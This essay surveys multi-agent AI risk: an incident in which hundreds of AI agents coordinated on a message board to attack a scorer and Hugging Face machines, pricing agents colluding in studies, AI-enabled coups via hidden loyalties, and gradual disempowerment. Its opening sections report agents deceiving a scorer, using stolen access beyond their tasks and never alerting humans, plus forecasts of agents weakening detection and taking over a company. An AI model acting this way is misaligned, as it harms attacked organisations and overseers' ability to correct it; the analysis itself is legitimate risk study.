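Some experiments that could help the group required an agent to risk its own task. Coordinators appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left. One agent volunteered for a test that might crash its own environment, and it never reported back. The others concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

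Another agent promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. A third agent told it that its own chances were already gone and that the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent appears to have given in, partly because it thought fairness required keeping its word.

These sacrifices look dramatic, but they don't require much concern for others. Suppose an agent has a chance c of passing its own task, and the experiment would destroy that chance. The result would raise the chance of each of N other agents by d. If the agent gives another's success a weight w compared with its own, it should volunteer when

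wNd > c.

An agent that has almost certainly failed already might have a 2 percent chance of passing (c = 0.02). If volunteering would raise 300 other agents' chances by one percentage point each, the agent should volunteer as long as w, the weight it gives another agent's success relative to its own, is above 0.0067. If its chance of passing were 50 percent, w would have to be above 0.17. Many volunteers believed they had already ruined their chances, so their behaviour shows that they gave other agents some weight, but not that they gave them much.

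Agents with more to lose were sometimes more careful. The agent that proposed one kind of risky experiment prepared its own version but cancelled it minutes before submitting its answer, because it decided that the danger to its own task outweighed what the group might learn.

### Why they joined, and what the others did

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. One agent could have several reasons:

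| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or login details for shared use | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

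The investigators didn't check these labels closely. Taken at face value, the labels suggest that most agents joined to find something useful for their own tasks, and that helping others was a minor motive. Yet agents usually shared what they found even when this didn't help their own tasks, and the investigators saw no agent leave the useful work to others and still enjoy the results. An agent can join for its own benefit and still share, because it loses little by sharing a discovery when nobody is competing for the same prize.

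Many agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but went on anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Only a few held back. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for permission to email a researcher about private data. A fourth vetoed the email as manipulation and it was never sent, so the group's rules could also restrain its members.

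No agent, including those that held back, told a human what was happening. In about 1,300 records, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some thought it wasn't their job, while others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. A few treated the message board as the authority and reported problems there. Plans that rely on AIs to watch each other need agents that alert people, and an agent that quietly refuses to join does little to protect those under attack.

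### A warning, or a crowd of bargainers

Cotra, speaking for herself rather than METR, calls the incident a major warning. Six months earlier, publicly known cheating typically meant a single agent editing a test or opening a file of answers. Compared with that, the incident feels to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. In August 2026 she expected that within six months agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside such a company, with copies running outside its control. Such a group could recruit newer models, weaken the systems meant to detect it, and gradually take over the company's research. Governments and armies might depend on the same models by then.

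Most of these steps require an aim that the agents didn't show. They worked hard to deceive an automated scorer but rarely seemed to care whether people noticed. Cotra acknowledges this but says they could easily have been stealthier if they had wanted to fool humans. She is right that the skills would transfer. But we can't tell from the incident how easily training could produce agents with that aim, so we don't know whether "halfway" is a fair estimate.

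The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Help peer*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. He quotes an agent that wrote to itself, "Help peer, but our task doesn't benefit," and then reasoned that helping might let the group find a method that worked for everyone. Goedecke takes this to suggest that agents cooperate when it serves their own tasks and don't regard another copy's task as theirs. He compares them to the Greek gods, who have separate interests and sometimes do each other favours. He sees the agents' fear of impostors as further evidence that they work together much as people do.

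The quarrels and the reasons in the table support him, but only a very small share of the messages were explicit bargains, and an agent that ended its own run couldn't collect a favour in return. More importantly, people can lose to a coalition that acts as one, even if it isn't a single mind. On 11 July, hundreds of agents dropped other work to attack the same target.

Michael Morris, who studies the psychology of groups, offers a third description in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (2026). He argues that the agents behaved like a human tribe, with norms, personal sacrifices and institutions that outlasted their members. The members of a swarm, by contrast, merely react to their neighbours. The handover of notes from one coordinator to the next fits his description well. His comparison with human evolution is less convincing, because models trained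 on human writing have already learned about vetoes and signatures and only have to apply them.

### One developer and one shared interest

The argument that AIs would ally against humans concerns rivals with different aims, and these agents were hardly rivals. About 95 percent were copies of a single research model and about 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, both from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, they ran under reduced safeguards. They had similar tasks, and one agent's success took nothing from another. But in Anthropic's conflict experiment, where only one agent could succeed, copies of the same model sabotaged each other.

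Training may also explain some of the cooperation. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. The agents often understood messages that seem to contain too little information, perhaps because similar models working on similar tasks could fill in the rest. Agents from different developers might find this harder. The investigators also mention improvised message boards among other companies' agents, but describe none shared by agents from several companies.

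The agents also showed no aim of taking power from humans. They sought login details and control of machines mainly to get a passing score. They depended on computers that people could switch off. The attack faded on 12 July after many agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators think that something outside the group probably shut them down.

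### What the investigators could check

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They couldn't question the research model that made up most of the group, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. The report stops at 13 July and leaves out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

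The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. These AI analysts made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. The investigators can't rule out that the analysts lied. About 7 percent of the records contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests.

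The size of the group is better established than its motives. The investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them, and they estimate that their records cover just over 90 percent of the board's activity. To judge motives, they had to trust both the agents' written reasoning and the AI analysts' reading of it. The investigation also didn't cover how training produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and a forecast like Cotra's needs those facts most.

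### Rival sellers that keep prices high

Pricing software is closer to the case of rival AIs, because each program works for a different owner. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds, each setting the price of one firm's product. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. The agents' instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. They could communicate only through their prices.

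Each unit cost 1 to make. Two firms that each chose their best price for a single round would charge 1.47, the competitive price, while an owner of both would charge 1.92. The agents consistently ended up above the competitive price. The firms' profits came close to a monopolist's when the instructions stressed profit. Prices and profits were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the agents were told that lower prices sell more.

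Under the study's demand formula, the two firms together sell about 94 units per round and earn about 45 at the competitive price. At the monopoly price, they sell about 73 units and earn about 68. Collusion at that price therefore earns the owners 23 more and costs customers about 39, including the value of purchases they no longer make.

The agents kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues returned to an early round of a completed run, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and found that the agent then charged more. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so other considerations probably mattered too. In February 2026, after two more years of progress in AI, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, and each firm still earned about 27 per round, compared with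 22 under competition and 34 under monopoly.

### Sellers whose agents come from different developers

Two copies of GPT-4 might arrive at the same high price simply because they reason alike. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this by having models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek compete in one market, which is the kind of test that the previous section called for. Four firms set prices for 200 rounds without communicating, and Lee ran each mixture of models 20 times. In the table, 0 percent means competitive profits and 100 percent means the profits of a monopoly:

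| Models setting the four prices | Average share of the extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Four GPT | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% |
| One of each | 2% |

The figure for GPT is negative because its prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that the firms lost sales, not because customers got lower prices.

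Prices could be high even when the models came from different developers, and the mixture of Gemini and Claude came closest to a monopoly. Across all mixtures, profits were not significantly lower than in markets with a single model. Customers did much better in the market with one model of each kind, where half of the runs ended near competitive profits. If mixing had no effect, that result would arise by chance about 1.7 percent of the time, or about 12 percent after correcting for the seven mixtures Lee tested. Diversity may therefore protect customers, but the evidence is weak. All four models were also their developers' cheapest, with reasoning set to the minimum.

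As in the earlier calculation for rival sellers, the threat of a price war can make undercutting unprofitable. In this market, a firm earns 0.20 per round at the monopoly price. If it cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 for one round, but only 0.08 per round afterward if the others respond by charging competitive prices permanently. The cut is profitable only if the firm's discount factor is below about 0.54, so even a fairly impatient seller would keep the high price.

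The agents in Lee's experiment seldom carried out this threat. Once prices had settled, Claude and Gemini lowered their own prices after only about one in five new undercuts. High prices seem to have lasted partly because few agents tried undercutting them, and a shrewder competitor might bring them down. Lee also reports an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Instructions that banned collusion didn't reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

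### Petrol stations in Germany

Similar effects have appeared in a real market, with older software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Because stations that choose such software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, the researchers used adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters, which should depend less on conditions at a single station.

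In an early version of the study, Assad and her co-authors found that the software raised margins, the difference between pump and wholesale prices, by 9 percent, but only where a station had competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when one station adopted the software and rose by 28 percent when both did. If the margin was 10 cents per litre, a 28 percent rise would add €1.40 to the price of 50 litres.

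The software didn't help stations without competitors, as it should have if it were simply better at predicting demand. This suggests that it weakened competition. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) concludes that the algorithms learned to collude. They may instead have just reacted so quickly to price cuts that cutting prices stopped being worthwhile, though customers would pay the same in either case.

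In both the laboratory and the German market, many AI systems act as one seller, and their owners gain at customers' expense. Neither case shows AIs combining against all humans. The owners remain independent of each other in everything except price, but customers lose the main benefit of having several sellers, which is that they can go elsewhere when one charges too much.

Customers then have to rely on the state, but competition law fits these cases badly. As Lee notes, it generally requires an agreement, and programs that only watch each other's prices may never make one. Owners may not know what their software is doing. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no, although GPT-4 agents in their experiment had kept prices high. They quote a May 2026 warning to companies from Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice: "'The model did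 it' is not compliance." Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that sellers can break the law without agreeing on anything.

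## Who controls the systems when they obey

Pricing software does what the seller wants, and customers pay more because of it. If all AI systems likewise did what they were told and never combined for purposes of their own, the division of power among people would depend on who gave the orders and whether those people could act without each other's permission.

### Companies, chips and states

Chatbot use has become less concentrated. ChatGPT's share of visits to the seven largest assistants fell from 73.1 percent in October 2025 to 56.6 percent in October 2026, according to estimates by the web analytics firm Similarweb relayed in Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). Gemini received 24.7 percent of visits in October 2026 and Claude 11.7 percent. The effective number of assistants, calculated as it was earlier for model families, rose from 1.8 to 2.5 over the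 year. But these figures leave out Chinese assistants such as Doubao, and website visits are a poor measure of the work that AI agents do inside companies.

The leading American developers are fairly evenly matched in computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates, with wide margins of error, that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1.0 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, but their share could grow quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 percent between them and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world total tripled, they would use about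 80 percent of it within five years.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Some of the companies they rent from are also competitors. Anthropic rents chips from Google and has agreed to rent an entire data centre from SpaceX.

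The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of AI computing power, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the chips in American data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that TSMC had 72.5 percent of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung came second with 5.9 percent. Both market shares cover chips of every kind, including those in phones.

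Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. Even if the rest were spread across many countries, the effective number of countries would be only about 1.9. China's position may weaken. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

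A developer can retrain a model and a data-centre owner can switch it off, while a chipmaker can only refuse future orders. But the American government has some legal authority over all five developers, the five largest owners of computing power, and Nvidia. Whether those companies count as separate powers depends heavily on whether they can refuse the government.

Developers that publish their models' weights spread control more widely. Epoch AI judges that open models such as DeepSeek's are not far behind the best. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If so, a group with a ninth of a leader's computing power could match the leader's present model in two years.

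But a group that has the weights still needs chips to run them. A ministry with enough chips for 10,000 copies can't compete with a company that runs 10 million. Being slightly behind could also come to matter much more. Davidson gives a 40 percent chance that, once AIs do all the work of AI research, better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months. At that pace, nine times the recent one, a group six months behind would lag by four and a half years of progress at the old rate.

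### Whose orders count

Even if an AI is perfectly obedient, it can be unclear whom it should obey. When an American official gives Claude a task, the official, the government department that bought access, the company that trained Claude and the courts may all want different things.

Anthropic and the US Department of Defense have fought for much of 2026 over who decides how the department can use Claude. The department wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies from countries the United States sees as adversaries.

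Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief that there were two designations, under separate laws. A federal court in California ruled against one of them in August. The government told an appeals court in Washington that the ruling had no bearing on the other designation because the two were distinct actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The appeals court's judges sounded sceptical of Anthropic's case at a hearing, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. Anthropic argues that the government is shutting it out for disagreeing with the administration.

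The dispute points to a problem for any army that uses a company's AI. Developers normally keep the ability to change their models to correct faults and enforce their terms. An army that depends on a model may reasonably fear that the developer will change it in the middle of a war. But if the developer gives up all influence over the model, it can't enforce its limits on surveillance and weapons and must rely on the army to follow them.

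Anthropic's lawyer argued in the appeal that a government that dislikes a model can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg. That would leave each side free to refuse the other. Having many developers protects a government from any one of them, but it also makes each developer a weaker check on the government. Suppose each developer has an 80 percent chance of refusing an improper order. The government needs only one to agree, and if five decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

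### Rulers who don't need soldiers

Davidson and his co-authors start from the fact that even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign or delay, and workers can strike. A small group can stage a coup if everyone else stands aside. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But coups are rare in established democracies, where soldiers mostly stay loyal to the constitution and expect others to do the same.

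Suppose a coup plotter needs the help of 50 officers, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that none of them does is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. If copies of one model run the 50 units instead, and they all respond alike with the same 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that none refuses is 95 percent. The plotter may also be able to test a copy in private beforehand, whereas asking an officer about a coup is dangerous.

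The AIs might be openly loyal to one leader. Developers will face pressure to build systems that follow the law, especially for armies, but leaders have reasons to want systems that put their orders first. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict, so the robots sometimes follow illegal orders. It is also hard to specify what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when two authorities each call the other's orders illegal and the AI knows only what its commanders tell it. A leader could use a good AI adviser to search for the legal argument most likely to persuade the robots.

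Hidden loyalties are harder to detect. Like a spy, an AI with a hidden loyalty appears to serve an institution while serving somebody else. Inserting such a loyalty today would take a lot of technical work by people who might reveal it. If AIs did that work, a chief executive could give the order without any other human knowing. Each generation of AIs could then plant the same loyalty in the next, eventually including AIs that control an army's weapons.

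Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release those that are best at hacking or designing weapons. A developer's executives might demand versions without safeguards, and once AIs replace the company's researchers, few people besides the executives would have a reason to use them. With these systems, a small group could break into an army's robots, design its own weapons in secret, or win elections and remove the checks on its power one by one.

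These dangers make each other worse. In another scenario, the head of a government AI project replaces his researchers with AIs that answer only to him, and has them build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system. Outside testers miss it because their own AIs aren't capable enough. The army buys the systems, and when he disagrees with the president about a war, he sends the army's robots to surround the White House.

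### Many suppliers, one beneficiary

The obvious precaution is to buy military AI from several companies. But their systems could still serve one person if they have something else in common:

| What the systems have in common | How one person could use it |
|---|---|
| A commander | Every supplier trains its systems to put the head of state's orders first |
| A designer | Every supplier uses the leading developer's AIs, which plant the same hidden loyalty |
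| Software | One flaw lets a hacker seize or disable most of the systems |
| An adviser | Most officers consult the same AI, which tells them all that the coup has succeeded |

Suppose five companies each supply a fifth of an army's robots, and a coup needs the robots of three. If each company independently has a 5 percent chance of selling robots with a hidden loyalty to the same person, the chance that at least three do is about 0.1 percent. If all five instead use the same AI to design their robots, and that AI has a 5 percent chance of having the hidden loyalty, the chance of losing the whole army is also 5 percent. That is more than 40 times as high, with the same number of companies.

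Contractors would have good reason to use the same AI if it were far better than the others. Davidson and colleagues also suggest that a leading developer could sabotage its competitors or even make those competitors' models secretly loyal to itself, though this would be risky if anyone could trace the attack.

### Safeguards and their limits

Under the proposed safeguards, developers would train AIs to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone plant a hidden loyalty in an AI or bypass a company's security. Governments would divide command of military AIs so that nobody could direct enough of them to seize power. They would also buy systems from several developers and make sure these didn't all rely on one developer's AIs.

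Independent auditors would check the models. *AI-Enabled Coups* cites an experiment by Marks and others in which teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, but a team that could only question the model did not. Auditors therefore need much more access than customers have. Companies could also record a digital fingerprint of a model's weights, to reveal any later change, and require several people to approve changes to the code. These measures have to bind senior executives, who are most able to get round them.

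Some misuse would look innocent in any single conversation. For example, lobbying is legal, and finding flaws in a network is the first step in both defending and attacking it. Companies could look for patterns in records of many conversations, but that is too late if an armed system can do the harm with one wrong act.

A leader might remove the safeguards. Davidson and his co-authors answer that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so making it harder could prevent most attempts. A government also can't rewrite a supplier's contract by itself, but it can punish the supplier. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a security risk after the company insisted on just two limits. AIs trained to uphold the law would have some advantages over soldiers, because nobody could bribe them or threaten their families. But armies would have to accept weapons that sometimes refuse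 orders, and the Pentagon's reaction to Anthropic suggests they might not.

*AI-Enabled Coups* assumes AIs far more capable than those of 2025 and doesn't estimate how many leaders would try to seize power. It also predicts fewer leading developers, because costs are rising, the leading developer's AIs may speed up its research, and governments may merge projects. It lists reasons to expect more, such as growing profits, the low cost of imitation and theft of weights, but considers them weaker. The evidence so far is mixed, since chatbot use has become less concentrated while chip ownership has become more so.

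A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* points out that a ruler may not keep the power that AIs seize for them. Somebody who uses AIs to take over a country has to trust the AIs and can't easily use other people to control them at the same time. The coup could hand power to the AIs if they are secretly misaligned, while a coup with obedient AIs replaces several human powers with one.

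### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. It argues that firms, states and culture serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work, which gives them a reason to keep people educated, healthy and fairly content even when nobody is voting on it.

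In the United States, labour has received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AIs do the work, firms no longer have to attract staff, and the households that buy their products no longer receive wages. Firms may then find it more profitable to sell to each other. People could still become richer for a while. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and households can buy 80 of them. If production rises to 1,000 and households can buy 160, they have twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from 80 to 16 percent. Kulveit and his co-authors call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is very rich.

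States need people to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and apply the law. A nationwide strike is a serious threat to a government that gets half its revenue from taxing work, but much less of a threat to one that gets 98 percent from AI companies. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, can already ignore their citizens more easily because they don't need their taxes, and they can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. They still depend on human soldiers, but AIs could end that dependence too.

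Culture may not be an exception, even though people enjoy stories and companionship for their own sake. Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AIs can spread ideas without that limit. In an early and mostly harmless example, people published their conversations with "Sydney", the moody character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. The text became part of later models' training data, and unrelated models such as Llama can now imitate the character after a few lines of prompting.

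Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on a healthy state to correct the economy, or a healthy culture to correct the state, often just moves the problem. A government could replace lost wages with a basic income, for example, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

Rivalry between institutions makes all of this harder to stop. Suppose two groups of firms each have half of a market. The first keeps people in charge of important decisions. The second doesn't, and grows 5 percent a year relative to the first. After 30 years, the firms that kept people in charge have about 19 percent of the market. The same holds between states, and the strongest economies could end up in the countries where citizens have the least influence. A single world authority could in principle forbid firms to remove people from these decisions, but a state with many rivals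 can forbid it only at home, and falls behind if it does.

Competition can limit human control even if every AI obeys a human. Suppose the director of a company orders its AIs to keep the human managers. The AIs comply, costs rise, and investors replace the director. The AIs will obey any order from the next director, who can keep the job only by giving orders that keep the company competitive.

### Shares, votes and AI advisers

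One reply is that people will own the companies, so they would get the profits without working and could vote as shareholders to make firms serve human wishes. This helps only those who own something, and only as long as somebody enforces their claims. Laws among the AIs might not protect those claims. Kulveit and his co-authors cite Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital doesn't preserve power when technology changes quickly. England's landowners were far richer than its entrepreneurs when the industrial revolution began, but still lost power to them.

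A household that lives on its capital also falls behind owners who reinvest everything. If capital earns 20 percent a year and the household spends 5 percentage points of that return, its wealth grows by 15 percent a year. After 20 years, the household is about 16 times richer, but its wealth relative to those owners has fallen to about 43 percent of what it was. Many people might not mind, since they would still be much richer than before. But the power to decide what the economy builds would shift to the owners who spend the least on themselves.

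Voting is a stronger reply, since a vote doesn't depend on the voter's work. Retired people have little work to withhold, yet governments still seek their votes. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. So institutions can keep serving people after the economic reason for doing so has weakened. However, retired people vote alongside workers who expect to retire one day, and Norway still needs its people to run its hospitals and defend its borders. Neither case shows what happens when a state needs almost nobody. A vote counts only if the losers give up office, and they have less reason to do so if nobody can strike, refuse orders or withhold taxes. Davidson and his co-authors expect the same loss of leverage to make coups easier.

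AI advisers could help people use the influence they have. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and keep up with faster institutions. A citizen could ask a delegate to read a long bill, find the clause that harms her, and contact others it affects. But most people would probably get their delegates from a few companies. Three companies receive 93 percent of the visits in Momentic's figures, and each could influence what millions of citizens learn about a law that regulates it. Open models would reduce that dependence for people who can run them.

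Delegates also have to cooperate, and in experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, separate agents often did worse than one shared coordinator, though better rules helped. Citizens might therefore be tempted to hand their decisions to a common system, whose controller would gain the power they had hoped to keep. Even a perfect adviser can only tell people how to use the leverage they already have, because it gives them nothing new to withhold.

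*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes other remedies, such as requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue to support human work, and tracking how much of the economy AIs direct. Kulveit and his co-authors expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more the limits cost, the more firms and states gain by evading them. They think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. I find their account of the incentives more convincing than their suggestion that the process could end in human extinction. For that to happen, people would have to keep losing influence long after the harm had become obvious to voters, owners and officials who still had some power to act.

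### A few powers, or many institutions without people

Human power can therefore shrink in two quite different ways while every AI obeys:

| | A few people command the AIs | Institutions stop needing people |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A ruler or small group | Firms and states, under pressure from rivals |
| Do rival institutions survive? | Perhaps only abroad | Yes |
| What have people lost? | Soldiers and officials who could refuse | Work, taxes and other things that institutions needed |
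| How fast could it happen? | Days, after a long preparation | Years or decades |
| What would more competing developers do? | Help, if they are truly independent | Possibly make it worse |

Counting centres of power would reveal a coup, because a coup reduces their number, but it could miss gradual disempowerment, which can leave the number unchanged. A hundred governments and ten thousand companies might still pursue their own aims and resist each other. But if the wishes of their citizens, staff and customers made no difference to what nearly all of them did, few would still be centres of human power.

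The remedies can also conflict. Sharing the best AIs among many independent companies makes it harder for one person to seize power, but it creates more rivals, each with a reason to replace its staff before the others do. Merging the companies into one public project could slow that race, but it would create a single organisation that somebody could capture. Keeping people in armies and public offices would help against both dangers, because a soldier can refuse an order and a government has to keep its soldiers willing to serve. But a country that does this alone may have a slower and more expensive army than its rivals, so it would probably need them to agree to do the same.
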